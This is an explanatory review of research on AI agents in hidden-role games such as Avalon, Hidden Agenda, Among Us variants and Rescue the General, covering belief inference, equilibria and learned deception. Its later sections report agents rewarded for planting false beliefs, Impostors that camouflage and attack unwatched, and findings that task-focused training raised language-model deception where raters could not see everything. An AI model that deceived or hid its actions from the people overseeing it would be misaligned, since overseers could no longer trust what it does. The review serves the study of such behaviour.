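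The players know more than the outside observer. If player 1 is in the Resistance, it knows that player 2 played the fail card. If player 3 is in the Resistance, it can also exclude every pair that includes itself, which raises its suspicion of player 1 from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers its suspicion of player 4 to 0.45.

Without the factor C, the failed mission would make player 1 look more trustworthy. If the Spies were players 3 and 4, for example, players 1 and 2 would certainly each have played success. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 1, which is higher than the 0.8 for a pair with one Spy on the mission. If the three impossible pairs kept this weight, the suspicion of player 1 would fall to 0.33 and that of player 3 would rise to 0.44.

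Tracking complete assignments instead of a separate score for each player also matters. Suppose players 1, 3 and 4 go on the next mission and one fail card appears again. Player 1 has now been on both failed missions, but the observer suspects player 1 slightly less than player 2 (0.52 versus 0.57). This is because if player 1 were a Spy together with player 3 or 4, both Spies would have been on the latest mission and would probably have played two fail cards.

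Language models can miss this kind of deduction. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-player game in which a mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. The fifth player, Eve, must be innocent, because each failed mission included one of the two saboteurs. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters did not reach this conclusion.

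A Spy can gain unearned trust by letting missions succeed more often than DeepRole expects. If the first mission had succeeded, the observer's suspicion of player 1 would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.15, because under the assumed strategies a Spy would probably have failed it. But if Spies always let the first mission succeed, its success is no evidence and suspicion should stay at 0.40. The deductions also depend on the rule that Resistance members never fail a mission. If they could fail one by accident, the observer could not rule out any pair after a single fail card.

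### Looking ahead with value networks

Even with a good belief, DeepRole cannot calculate every possible continuation of the game, so it looks ahead to the next proposal and uses a neural network to estimate how the game will go from there. It has 45 of these networks, one for each of the five proposals that can occur at each of nine possible scores. There are nine scores because each side has won zero, one or two missions before the game is decided.

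A network receives the identity of the proposing player and the 60 probabilities in the belief. It has two hidden layers of 80 units each, followed by what Serrino and colleagues call a win-probability layer, which estimates the Resistance's chance of winning under each of the 60 assignments. If that chance is 0.6, and a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the position is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 to a Resistance member and −0.2 to a Spy. For each player, the program weights these values by the belief and adds them up over the assignments that the player cannot tell apart. For someone who knows only that they are in the Resistance, the sum covers every assignment in which they are neither Merlin nor a Spy.

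Under the rules, teammates win or lose together, and this design builds that fact into the network so the network does not have to learn it. According to the conference slides, the network estimates 60 values instead of 300.

Serrino and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game. For the last stages, CFR could calculate the results directly. The networks trained on those results then supplied the values for earlier stages. Each network learned from 120,000 sampled situations, each of which CFR solved with 1,500 iterations. The process took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics processor, and used no human games.

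During a game, DeepRole reruns CFR from the current position and belief. The same belief can therefore lead it to approve a team in one position and reject it in another, depending on the score and the number of proposals left, rather than applying a fixed threshold for trust. As Merlin, it also has to consider how much its vote would reveal to the Assassin. In one recorded game, Merlin repeatedly voted against teams without Spies to look uninformed, which frustrated a human teammate. In another, a human Merlin kept proposing teams without Spies, and a DeepRole Assassin identified him.

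### Tests against other programs

Serrino and colleagues compared DeepRole with five other programs. One played at random. LogicBot followed hand-written rules. It listed the role assignments consistent with what it had seen and, as a Resistance member, picked one at random and acted as if it were true. Another used CFR on a simplified version of Avalon, and the last two searched through simulated games. The researchers added either DeepRole or a rival program to a group of four and compared the win rates, with more than 20,000 games for each group. Adding DeepRole always gave a higher win rate than adding a rival when at least two of the four were already DeepRole, and usually did when fewer were.

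To see which parts mattered, the researchers simulated a population in which successful versions of the program spread at the expense of others. The full program was the strongest, followed by a version without the win-probability layer, then one without either that layer or the deduction step. The networks without the layer also needed more training data and made larger errors on new positions. No version lacked only the deduction step, so these tests show that deduction helps a program without the layer, but not how much it adds to the full program.

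More calculation before each move also helped. Among versions that ran 10, 30 and 100 iterations of CFR, those that ran more took over from a wider range of starting populations. But each version could also persist once it was common, so playing well depended partly on fitting in with the rest of the group.

### Games with people

DeepRole played on ProAvalon, a website for playing Avalon. The researchers collected 2,189 games that mixed humans and DeepRole agents, and all the humans knew which players were programs. The humans could use the chat, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. The table gives the win rate of the fifth player in a group, with the number of results in brackets.

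| Fifth player | Joining four DeepRole agents | Joining four humans |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 46.9% (7,500) | 60.0% (80) |
| Human | 38.8% (1,451) | 48.1% (1,675) |

DeepRole did better than a human in both settings, but the evidence from groups of four humans is weak: the difference is 11.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.6. DeepRole also happened to be a Spy in 43 of its 80 games (54%), compared with an expected 40%. Spies won more often than Resistance members, so this raised its overall win rate. It won 51.4% of its games in the Resistance and 67.4% as a Spy, compared with 40.3% and 59.7% for humans. With the expected mix of roles, it would have won about 57.8% overall, reducing its advantage to 9.7 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. The results suggest that DeepRole was a better partner than the average human on the site, but its advantage may have been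 very small.

The results for groups with four DeepRole agents come from far more games, but they are harder to interpret because a human may not share the conventions of agents trained by self-play. The humans in these groups also had nobody to talk to.

Serrino and colleagues also checked DeepRole's belief against the true roles. When DeepRole was a Resistance member among four humans, its belief moved quickly towards the true pair of Spies in games where three missions succeeded, but it had often not identified them in games where three missions failed. Its belief also improved when it only watched games between humans, so its model of how people play was at least partly right.

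Later programs use what players say. GRAIL (Rahimirad and colleagues) plays for the loyal side in six-player games without Merlin. A neural network trained on more than 100,000 games estimates roles from the teams, votes and mission results. A language model reads the chat only to judge whether each player should look more suspicious, less suspicious or the same. This judgment moves the player's starting probability up or down from 0.5, slightly early in the game and more later. GRAIL won 67% of its games in a study with novice human players. *CSP4SDG* (2025) divides the evidence in a similar way. It uses fail cards to rule out role assignments, and statements and votes to make the remaining ones more or less likely. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) instead rewards language models for good results in Avalon.

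### What regret minimization guarantees

DeepRole beat particular opponents in tests, but a cleverer team of Spies might still beat it easily. In a two-player zero-sum game, theory would settle this, because CFR's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium as the algorithm runs. In such an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and a player who follows it is sure to get at least the value of the game on average. Neither the convergence nor the guaranteed payoff carries over to games with more players.

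In general, CFR leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *Easy as ABCs* (2024) explains. This means that no player could have done better over the whole run by always using one fixed strategy. The condition is weak enough that, in an example from Gibson's *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), a player in such an equilibrium uses one action a quarter of the time even though another action always gives one point more.

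Gibson also proves that, under certain conditions, CFR avoids such mistakes. It stops using actions that are always worse than an alternative, then actions that become always worse once the other players have stopped using their own such actions, and so on. Gibson's CFR program won the three-player events at the 2012 computer poker championship. CFR can therefore produce strong play among several players, but avoiding obvious mistakes is a much weaker guarantee than safety against the best possible Spies.

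Even if DeepRole were proven to have reached a Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium could still be a bad one. Carminati and colleagues point out that teammates can get stuck in a bad equilibrium because none of them can improve the result alone. For instance, if the whole Resistance votes for a poor mission team, one member who votes differently may not change the outcome.

### An equilibrium for the whole team

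Carminati and colleagues' own definition starts by splitting each player in two. Player 1⁺ makes the decisions if player 1 turns out to be loyal, and player 1⁻ makes them if player 1 is a Spy. The others see what player 1 does but not which version is acting. All the loyal versions are now on one fixed team and all the Spy versions on the other, and the value of the game is

max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ]

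Here x is the set of strategies for the loyal versions, y is the set for the Spy versions, and u is the chance that the loyal team wins. In a hidden-role equilibrium, the loyal team uses the x that maximizes u against the Spies' best response.

The calculation uses an imaginary mediator who is always loyal. Every loyal player privately tells the mediator what they know and follows the mediator's advice. Spies can lie to the mediator and ignore the advice. The mediator and the Spies are then the only two decision-makers, and their goals are opposite, so CFR's guarantee applies again. A variant of CFR solved the largest version of Avalon that Carminati and colleagues tried to within 0.001 in under ten minutes. They then used linear programming to find the exact values. The table shows the loyal team's chance of winning.

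| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin, and one Spy hidden from Merlin | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin, and both Spies hidden from Merlin | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, one hidden Spy, and two roles that confuse or clarify who Merlin is | 0.558 | Too large to solve |

Some of these values have simple explanations. In the five-player game without special roles, two missions need two players and three need three. The Spies lose nothing by letting both small missions succeed, like the patient Spy in the earlier example, so the observer learns nothing from those missions. The loyal team therefore has to win one of the large ones. Only one of the ten possible teams of three contains no Spy, and the loyal team gets three tries, so its chance of winning is 3/10.

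Merlin tells the mediator who the Spies are. The Spies can also claim to be Merlin, but there are never more than three claims, so the mediator has enough large missions to try the team that each claim implies. The loyal team always completes three missions, and the Assassin can do no better than guess among its three members, which gives the value of 2/3.

Merlin is useful even if he knows nothing about the Spies. In the version where both are hidden, Merlin (player A) can identify himself privately to the mediator, who then knows one loyal player. The mediator sends ABC, then ABD, then ABE. Only six teams of three contain A, so each has a 1/6 chance of being the loyal team. If the first team succeeds, the Assassin has a 1/3 chance of finding Merlin. If either of the others does, the Assassin knows that Merlin is A or B and has a 1/2 chance. The loyal team therefore wins with probability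 1/6 × 2/3 + 2/6 × 1/2 = 5/18, or 0.278. If Merlin did not identify himself, the probability would be 3/10 × 2/3 = 0.2. The Spies could also claim to be Merlin, but they would gain nothing by it.

### How much depends on private communication

All these values are for games in which players can send one another private messages, which lets them replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol. Carminati and colleagues use a simpler game to show how much private messages can matter. Each of five players picks 0 or 1, and one of them, chosen at random, is a saboteur. The loyal players win only if all five choices match. If they cannot communicate, they win 1 game in 16. Public discussion does not help, because the saboteur hears everything and can pick the less likely number. With private messages, the loyal players win 1 game in 6.

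DeepRole had no private channel. In all-DeepRole groups, the Resistance won 34.4% of games, about half of the 66.7% that a loyal team could secure with private messages. The missing channel may explain much of the difference, but DeepRole's strategy may also fall short of what silent players could achieve. The equilibrium value assumes perfect Spies, and real Spies can be easier to beat. In WhoaWhoa's logs, loyal human players won about half of all games without Merlin, across all group sizes, although perfect Spies would hold them to 30% with five players and 33% with six.

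Carminati and colleagues do not show how to calculate the best play when players can talk only in public, which is how people normally play Avalon. They prove that the problem is computationally hard in general, and do not know whether any method is guaranteed to solve it in finite time.

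## Hidden Agenda: learning suspicion from movement and votes

DeepRole could calculate its belief about players' roles because a game of Avalon produces a short list of proposals, votes and mission results. A rule for inferring a player's role from their route through a building is much harder to write down. Kopparapu and colleagues built Hidden Agenda, a game partly inspired by the video game *Among Us*, to test whether agents could learn to judge one another from movement and votes alone.

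### Fuel, freezing and voting

The game takes place on a spaceship, a grid of 40 by 31 squares. Four Crewmates collect fuel cells from rooms near the corners and drop them into a grate in the centre, carrying at most two at a time. The Impostor, who knows everyone's role, tries to stop them with a beam that freezes a Crewmate for the rest of the game. The beam reaches two squares ahead and one to either side, and takes time to recharge.

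Players see nine squares ahead, five to either side and one behind. A shared bar shows how much fuel the group has delivered, but not who delivered it. So a Crewmate has to be near the others to learn anything about them, which may also bring it within range of the beam.

A vote starts when a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees it fire, or when 200 steps have passed since the last vote. The game moves the active players to a voting room for 25 steps. At each step, they can vote for someone or abstain, and they can see everyone's votes from the previous step. Only the votes at the last step count. A player who receives at least half of them goes to jail for the rest of the game.

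The first 24 votes are not binding, so they are a form of cheap talk. They are also the players' only way to communicate, whereas players in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discuss their suspicions in words.

The Crewmates win if they deliver enough fuel or jail the Impostor. The Impostor wins when only one Crewmate is still active. Jailed and frozen Crewmates both count as inactive, so a mistaken vote helps the Impostor as much as a successful shot. If neither side has won after 3,000 steps, the game is a draw.

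Each player gets 4 points if their team wins and loses 4 if it loses. This reward may arrive thousands of steps after the moves that led to it, so the researchers added smaller ones along the way, known as shaping rewards. A Crewmate gets 0.25 points for picking up a fuel cell and 0.25 for delivering it. The Impostor gets 1 point for freezing a Crewmate, who loses 1.

The shaping rewards can add up to as much as the reward for winning. Kopparapu and colleagues tried targets of 32 and 40 fuel cells. If the Crewmates shared the lower target equally, each would deliver eight cells and earn 4 points for them. With the 4 points for winning, each would earn 8 points from a win by fuel, but not much more than 4 from jailing the Impostor at the first vote.

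### Training the memory to hold roles

Kopparapu and colleagues compared two agents. The first is a standard actor-critic, in which the actor chooses actions and learns by policy gradient, and the critic estimates the expected return. The actor and critic both use a memory of 128 numbers, which a neural network updates at every step. A standard additional task trains the memory to tell nearby moments apart, but otherwise the agent learns what to store only from reward.

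Reward gives an agent only a weak signal of what to remember about other players. Suppose a Crewmate sees the orange player chase the pink one. Remembering this increases its reward only if it later votes for orange and enough others do too. Until that happens fairly often, training does little to make the network store who chased whom, and a Crewmate that doesn't remember the chase can't learn to use it when voting.

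The second agent has an additional small network that reads the memory and predicts each player's role. During training, a program compares the prediction with the true roles and calculates a penalty, or loss. With a single Impostor, the usual form of this loss is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the true Impostor. A Crewmate that suspects the four others equally has a loss of 1.39. Raising p to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.22, while a confident mistake that leaves p at 0.05 raises it to 3.0.

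To reduce the loss, the program then adjusts both the small network and the larger network that maintains the memory. If remembering the chase improves the prediction, the larger network learns to store it in the memory, even if the Crewmates lose the game. The actor reads the same memory, so it can learn to use this information when it votes or decides whom to avoid.

The researchers use the true roles only as an answer key during training. In a game, the actor needs only its memory and what it can see, so the researchers can remove the prediction network and the critic. The agent's suspicions are implicit in the 128 numbers, whereas DeepRole keeps an explicit probability for each assignment of roles.

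The second agent also had a better-informed critic, which received the true roles and each player's distance during training. This makes the critic's estimates more accurate and learning less noisy. Because Kopparapu and colleagues made both changes at once, their results don't show how much role prediction contributed by itself.

### Three outcomes of training

The researchers trained each type of agent in ten separate runs of a billion steps. Every run had five agents learning together, one always as the Impostor and four always as Crewmates. For each kind of win, the table shows how many runs ended with it as the most common.

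| Most common result | Standard agent | Agent trained to predict roles |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor wins by freezing Crewmates | 10 | 5 |
| Crewmates vote the Impostor out | 0 | 3 |
| Crewmates deliver the fuel | 0 | 2 |

The changes probably helped the Crewmates. Five runs favoured Crewmates, and all five were among the second agent's ten. If the changes had made no difference, there would be only a 1.6% chance of this. But ten runs are too few to show how often the method works. The true share of runs favouring Crewmates could plausibly be between about 19% and 81%.

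The split also depends on the game's settings. Kopparapu and colleagues tried various fuel targets, recharge times and shaping rewards, with one run for each, and chose the combination that produced the most varied strategies. A beam that recharged faster would have favoured the Impostor.

The runs all began with a similar mix of results, but they soon diverged, and each then changed little. According to Kopparapu and colleagues, one team began to win so quickly that the other had too little experience to learn a counter-strategy. For example, Crewmates who are frozen within minutes rarely get to practise voting.

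In the runs that Crewmates came to dominate, their prediction loss fell sharply early in training. This suggests that they won because they learned to recognise the Impostor before it learned to hide. But winning could also have improved their predictions, since Crewmates who survive longer have more time to watch the Impostor.

By the end of training, the loss was similar in all three groups of runs, presumably because the Impostors had improved. A similar average loss doesn't necessarily mean the Crewmates were equally good at voting. Crewmates that usually jail the Impostor at the first vote, for instance, make most of their predictions at the start of a game, when they have little evidence.

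### Partners who vote alike

In runs where Crewmates won by delivering fuel, they tended to move in pairs, a tactic human players of *Among Us* also use. If the Impostor freezes one member of a pair, the other can see it and trigger a vote, unless the beam hits both.

But a Crewmate that pairs up with the Impostor has no witness. This would happen a quarter of the time if Crewmates chose partners at random, so pairing is much safer once they have some idea of who the Impostor is.

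To check whether the pairs were real, Kopparapu and colleagues recorded ten games between trained agents and measured the average distance between every two players and how often their final votes matched. They then listed the two closest Crewmates first, followed by the other two. The Crewmates in each pair stood out as close together and also tended to vote the same way.

The distances are weak evidence of partnership, because two of any four players will always be closest, and ten games is a small sample. The matching votes are more informative, since the researchers did not use them to choose the pairs. But players in the same room see the same events, so they might vote alike without treating each other as partners. The analysis also doesn't show whether Crewmates in pairs were frozen less often than those who worked alone.

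### How an innocent player went to jail

Kopparapu and colleagues describe one game in which the Crewmates first jailed one of their own. The Impostor, playing as orange, stayed close to the pink Crewmate and then tried to freeze it but missed. The others apparently could not tell which of the two had fired. They voted mostly for orange or pink, and a majority eventually settled on pink.

If pink had been the Impostor, the game would have ended there, so a player who was sure that either orange or pink had fired could have concluded that it was orange. But the Impostor was still free, and it followed the green Crewmate, tried to freeze it and missed again.

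In the second vote, green voted for orange at almost every step. Blue voted for pink, who was already in jail, and the Impostor switched its vote from green to blue. Purple eventually joined green in voting for orange, and because only four players were still active, those two votes were enough for the Crewmates to win.

The Crewmates may have won because the Impostor missed a second time, rather than because they drew the right conclusion from the first vote. If they didn't draw that conclusion, one possible reason is that training adjusted the memory over stretches of only 100 steps, while votes can be 200 steps apart. Green's steady voting may have persuaded purple, which would mean that votes worked as communication, but a single game can't establish that.

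### The same opponents for a billion steps

In each run, every Crewmate trained against the same Impostor, which never played any other role. Colours changed from game to game, so a Crewmate could not learn to distrust a particular colour, but it could learn to recognise how that particular Impostor moved. It would then predict roles well in training but might not recognise a different Impostor. If the agents had swapped roles between games, their individual habits would not have revealed their roles.

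Kopparapu and colleagues use "equilibria" to describe the three outcomes that the agents tended to settle into as they learned together. They note that these are not Nash equilibria, so one player might still do better by changing only its own policy. One could check for this by stopping the Crewmates from learning and training a new Impostor against them, as Piche and colleagues did with their negotiating agents. In runs where the original Impostor lost so quickly that it stopped learning much, a new one might find a weakness that it had missed.

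Other experiments show how much agents can come to depend on familiar partners. In one version of a game called Laser Tag, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that agents could expect to lose 34.2% of their reward when paired with an agent from another run of the same training. Agents had no such loss in two other games, presumably because those games did not require coordination. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) describes agents that always trained with the same partners and then could not cooperate with a newcomer. It recommends training with a wide variety of partners.

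### Tests with unfamiliar players

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes Hidden Agenda in a large collection of games for testing agents with players they have never met. In one test, trained Crewmates face an Impostor that attacks at the first opportunity and takes little care to avoid witnesses. In another, two trained Crewmates join two unfamiliar ones against an Impostor that hunts Crewmates. In the third, a trained Impostor faces Crewmates that run away when chased but are not very good at identifying it.

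None of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues tested had learned to predict roles, so these tests don't show whether that skill carries over to new opponents. The tests would also be fairly easy for an agent that could predict roles, because an Impostor that attacks in front of witnesses is much easier to identify than one that waits until it is alone with its victim.

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, provide better evidence from a cooperative game in which two cooks often lose sight of each other. Their agent has a separate memory that learns to predict where its partner is and what the partner will do next. As in Hidden Agenda, the agent is given the correct answers only during training. The researchers also improved the simulated partners it trained with, then tested it with 12 new ones. The table shows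 its average reward in one kitchen.

| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 163.3 |
| Better simulated partners | 181.6 |
| Predicting the partner | 183.1 |
| Both changes | 249.0 |

Prediction added about 20 points with the original simulated partners, which could be chance, and 67 points with the better simulated partners. Learning to predict a partner may therefore be most useful when the training partners are a good sample of those the agent will meet later.

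Yang and colleagues also blocked the predictions from reaching the part of the agent that chooses actions. Its reward fell, especially with partners who were most often out of sight, so the agent had been using the predictions. A similar test in Hidden Agenda could show whether Crewmates use the role information in their memory when they vote.

Both cooks wanted the same thing, however, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. An Impostor does have a reason to mislead others, but it may also struggle with unfamiliar players. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) had language models play a version of *Among Us* and found signs that Impostors were worse at deceiving a different model than at deceiving a copy of themselves.

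### How an Impostor can avoid suspicion

Some Impostors in Hidden Agenda learned to freeze only Crewmates who were alone. A freeze that no one sees doesn't trigger a vote, and at the next scheduled vote the survivors have little evidence except who was near the victim.

The Impostor also has to look harmless between attacks. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lies We Can See*, using a three-dimensional version of *Among Us* played by models that process images and text. The more successful Impostor models differed from the others most in their camouflage, such as pretending to do a task or wandering around like an ordinary Crewmate. These Impostors had a map of the whole area. When the researchers limited them to a first-person view, they killed no one in ten games. The Impostors in Hidden Agenda learned to hunt with a limited view, but they had a billion steps of practice.

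An Impostor in Hidden Agenda can carry fuel as camouflage with little harm to its own chances of winning, but each cell it delivers brings the Crewmates closer to victory. For a Crewmate, seeing another player deliver fuel is therefore better evidence of loyalty than only seeing that player carry it. However, with a target of 32 cells, an Impostor could deliver two or three to gain the others' trust and still have plenty of time to freeze them.

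## Rescue the General: agents rewarded for misleading others

The Impostor in Hidden Agenda gained from looking innocent only if that helped it win. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game called Rescue the General and rewarded deception directly, by giving one player a bonus for creating false beliefs about its role.

### Three teams with different goals

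In the main version of the game, six soldiers move around a map of 32 by 32 squares. Four blue soldiers know which direction the general is in and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier doesn't know where the general is and tries to find and shoot him. One green soldier earns points by cutting down trees, whatever happens to the general.

Red gets 10 points if it kills the general, loses 10 if blue rescues him, and gets 5 if time runs out. Soldiers can only move and shoot, and they see at most six squares ahead. Red can see which team a nearby soldier belongs to, but blue and green can't. A blue soldier therefore has to find partners for the rescue without knowing which of the others is red.

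Red has to search for the general to win, but searching can reveal its role. Walking among the trees makes red look green but brings it no closer to the general. How much an action reveals also depends on what others think red knows. If red shoots towards the general, a blue soldier will take the shot as strong evidence of red's role if he believes red has seen the general, but may not if he believes red hasn't.

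### A reward for false beliefs

Aitchison and colleagues call their method Bayesian belief manipulation. Red estimates how an observer would apply Bayes' rule, as DeepRole does in Avalon, after seeing red take an action a. It then receives a bonus based on the result:

ρ = π_red(a | h) / Σ π_z(a | h) P(z)

bonus = −ln ρ

- h is red's estimate of what the observer thinks red has seen so far.
- π_z(a | h) is the probability that a soldier from team z would take action a after seeing h.
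- P(z) is red's estimate of how likely the observer currently thinks it is that red belongs to team z.
- The sum Σ runs over all the teams.

The observer's belief that the soldier is red gets multiplied by ρ. If ρ is below 1, the belief falls and the bonus is positive.

Suppose there are only two possible roles, red and green, and the observer considers them equally likely. The soldier can either walk to a tree or search the map.

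| Action | Probability if red | Probability if green | ρ | New belief in red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a tree | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.69 |
| Search the map | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −0.29 |

If the observer were already 99% sure that the soldier was red, walking to a tree would earn the soldier a bonus of only 0.02, so it would have little reason to keep pretending.

A large bonus also depends on observers being wrong about how red soldiers behave. If red walks to a tree 20% of the time, as observers expect, its average bonus is −0.09. If it starts walking to trees every time, it earns 0.69, but only until observers learn that red soldiers do this. Once observers know red's actual policy, its average bonus is at most zero, which it gets by acting exactly as green would. Red can then hide its role, but it can no longer make observers favour the wrong role on average.

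### What the bonus changed

Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of agents, with four runs in each. In one group, red received only the game's rewards. In the other, it also received the bonus, which made up about a quarter of its reward. Blue and green never received a bonus.

Each agent used a second neural network to calculate the bonus. This network predicted the other agents' roles and what those agents were predicting about the agent itself. It learned from the other agents' actual predictions, which a deceiver outside a simulation could not see. The agents no longer needed this network after training.

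The table gives the results at the end of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Red without bonus | Red with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's average score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

The bonus seems to have made blue's beliefs less accurate, but the evidence is weak. If the two errors are independent, the difference is 0.09 ± 0.11, so it could be due to chance. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player relying only on the size of each team would score 0.659, and conclude that deceptive red agents left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. But 0.659 is also within the margin of error.

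The improvement in red's score is clearer, though it appeared only at the end of training. Aitchison and colleagues don't give win rates, but red gets either 5 or 10 points whenever it prevents a rescue, so its scores suggest that it did so in roughly 14% to 19% of games with the bonus and 6% to 9% without it. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive red agents but eventually did as well as before.

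The effect may have been small because the network predicting roles was separate from the one choosing blue's actions. Red could therefore cause wrong role predictions without changing what blue soldiers did. In Hidden Agenda, by contrast, agents used the same memory to predict roles and to choose actions.

Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus. Green learned to deceive even though it never received a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that once red had learned to look green, blue became hostile to anyone who looked green, so the real green soldier had to disguise itself to survive.

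### Changing beliefs only when it helps

Red's bonus rewards a false belief even if it doesn't help red win. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) instead uses only the game's reward. A neural network learns how valuable the observers' possible beliefs are to the agent, and training favours actions that should lead to valuable beliefs a few steps later. The agent can learn to hide its role from opponents and reveal it to allies.

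The table compares win rates in percent, with standard errors. The last method looked three steps ahead.

| Training | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 10.1 ± 4.2 | 34.3 ± 3.2 |
| Bonus for false beliefs | 4.7 ± 1.1 | 24.3 ± 9.8 |
| Beliefs valued by game reward | 20.5 ± 13.8 | 42.3 ± 8.8 |

Agents with the bonus did worst in both games, which Sane and colleagues attribute to unnatural caution that observers could easily detect. Most of these differences are small compared with their uncertainty, however. The clearest improvement came in Avalon, where an agent that estimated each observer's beliefs separately and looked one step ahead won 55.7 ± 4.8% of games. Looking further ahead can lower the win rate because errors in the estimated beliefs accumulate. In Rescue the General, the agent won only 6.6% of games when it looked five steps ahead.

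The agents trained and played against opponents that were learning alongside them, so these results don't show whether the same tricks would fool other opponents.

### How an observer can discount what it sees

A blue soldier could protect itself by expecting red to pose as green. Alon and colleagues model this kind of scepticism with a buyer who picks a fruit and a seller who then sets prices. Each agent above the lowest level of reasoning assumes that its partner reasons exactly one level below it.

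| Level | Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Ignores the seller and picks the fruit that is worth more after the walk |
| 0 | Seller | Takes the buyer's choice at face value |
| 1 | Buyer | Picks a fruit partly to mislead a level-0 seller |
| 2 | Seller | Allows for the tricks of a level-1 buyer |
| 3 | Buyer | Looks for tricks that still work on a level-2 seller |

If the apple is at most two steps away and the orange at least eight, the level-1 buyer takes the apple whichever fruit it prefers. A level-2 seller knows this, so it learns nothing from the choice and charges the same for both fruits. But if the buyer walks a long way to the apple, the seller takes this as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples, because a bluffing buyer would have picked the nearby orange.

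Suppose half of all buyers prefer apples and half prefer oranges. If buyers were not trying to mislead anyone, 95% of those who prefer apples and 30% of those who prefer oranges would take a nearby apple. After seeing a buyer take it, a trusting seller would estimate the probability that the buyer prefers apples as 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 0.76. A sceptical seller who expects both kinds of buyer to take the apple 95% of the time would keep the estimate at 0.5.

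If the buyer is honest, the sceptical seller has ignored useful information. A seller who thought honest and manipulative buyers were equally common would end up in between, at about 0.60. The sellers in the model can't hedge like this, because each assumes a single level of reasoning.

The level-3 buyer gains little from its extra depth of reasoning because a seller who ignores most signals is hard to mislead. The buyer can try small tricks only when the fruits are at similar distances. The computation required also grows quickly with depth. With ten possible models of a partner, a level-3 agent may have to solve 1,000 planning problems.

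### When the observer is too suspicious

Deeper reasoning can also lead an agent to misread a simple partner. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* studies this in a game where a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything that round.

Some senders start by offering nothing and raise their offer only when the receiver refuses. Others make random offers. A level-0 receiver learns to refuse low offers from the first kind of sender, but it accepts almost any offer from a random sender because refusing would not change the next offer. A level-1 sender exploits this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which makes it look random, and then making very low offers.

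A level-2 receiver recognises this trick and refuses low offers, so it earns more than a level-0 receiver. But *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* finds that when the sender really is random, the level-2 receiver takes five rounds on average to detect this, compared with two for the level-0 receiver. The level-2 receiver does even worse against the simple sender that raises its offer after a refusal. It mistakes this sender for a random one and accepts its low offers, so it never discovers that refusing would bring better ones.

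In these models, an agent does best when it reasons one level deeper than its partner. A deceiver needs to predict how the observer will interpret its actions, and the observer needs to anticipate this. Usually, neither can be sure how deeply the other reasons.

An observer may still notice that something is wrong without understanding how it is being deceived. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives a level-0 receiver two checks. One compares the sender's offers with those that each familiar type of sender would typically make. The other compares the receiver's earnings with what it should expect from that type. If no type passes both checks, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and retaliates by refusing offers, even though this also costs it money.

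A level-1 sender that knew about the checks had to vary its offers and make them more generous, which narrowed the gap between the two agents' earnings. Strict checks also flagged some senders that really were random, which lowered the receiver's earnings.

### Deception without a reward for it

*AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes agents explicitly rewarded for deception in training from agents that come to deceive without that reward. Aitchison and colleagues' red agents with the bonus are a clear example of the first kind. They show that agents can learn to mislead others when rewarded for it, but not how often agents would do so without the reward. The level-1 buyers, who mislead the seller only to save money, are closer to the second kind, although the researchers gave them a ready-made model of how the seller thinks.

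Evidence is mixed on whether training language models to succeed at a task makes them more deceptive. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for task success alone raised deception to nearly 100% in tasks where raters could not see everything the agent did. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), rewarding business outcomes did not clearly increase deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that bidding agents lied more when explicitly permitted to deceive, but did not win more often.

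*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would deceive one another without being told to. Four agents choose among four rooms, three of which contain food. An agent gets 2 points for having a food room to itself and 1 for sharing it with one other, but loses a point for entering the fourth room, the "death room". Only one agent knows which room that is. It is told that this knowledge is secret and that it should maximise its score.

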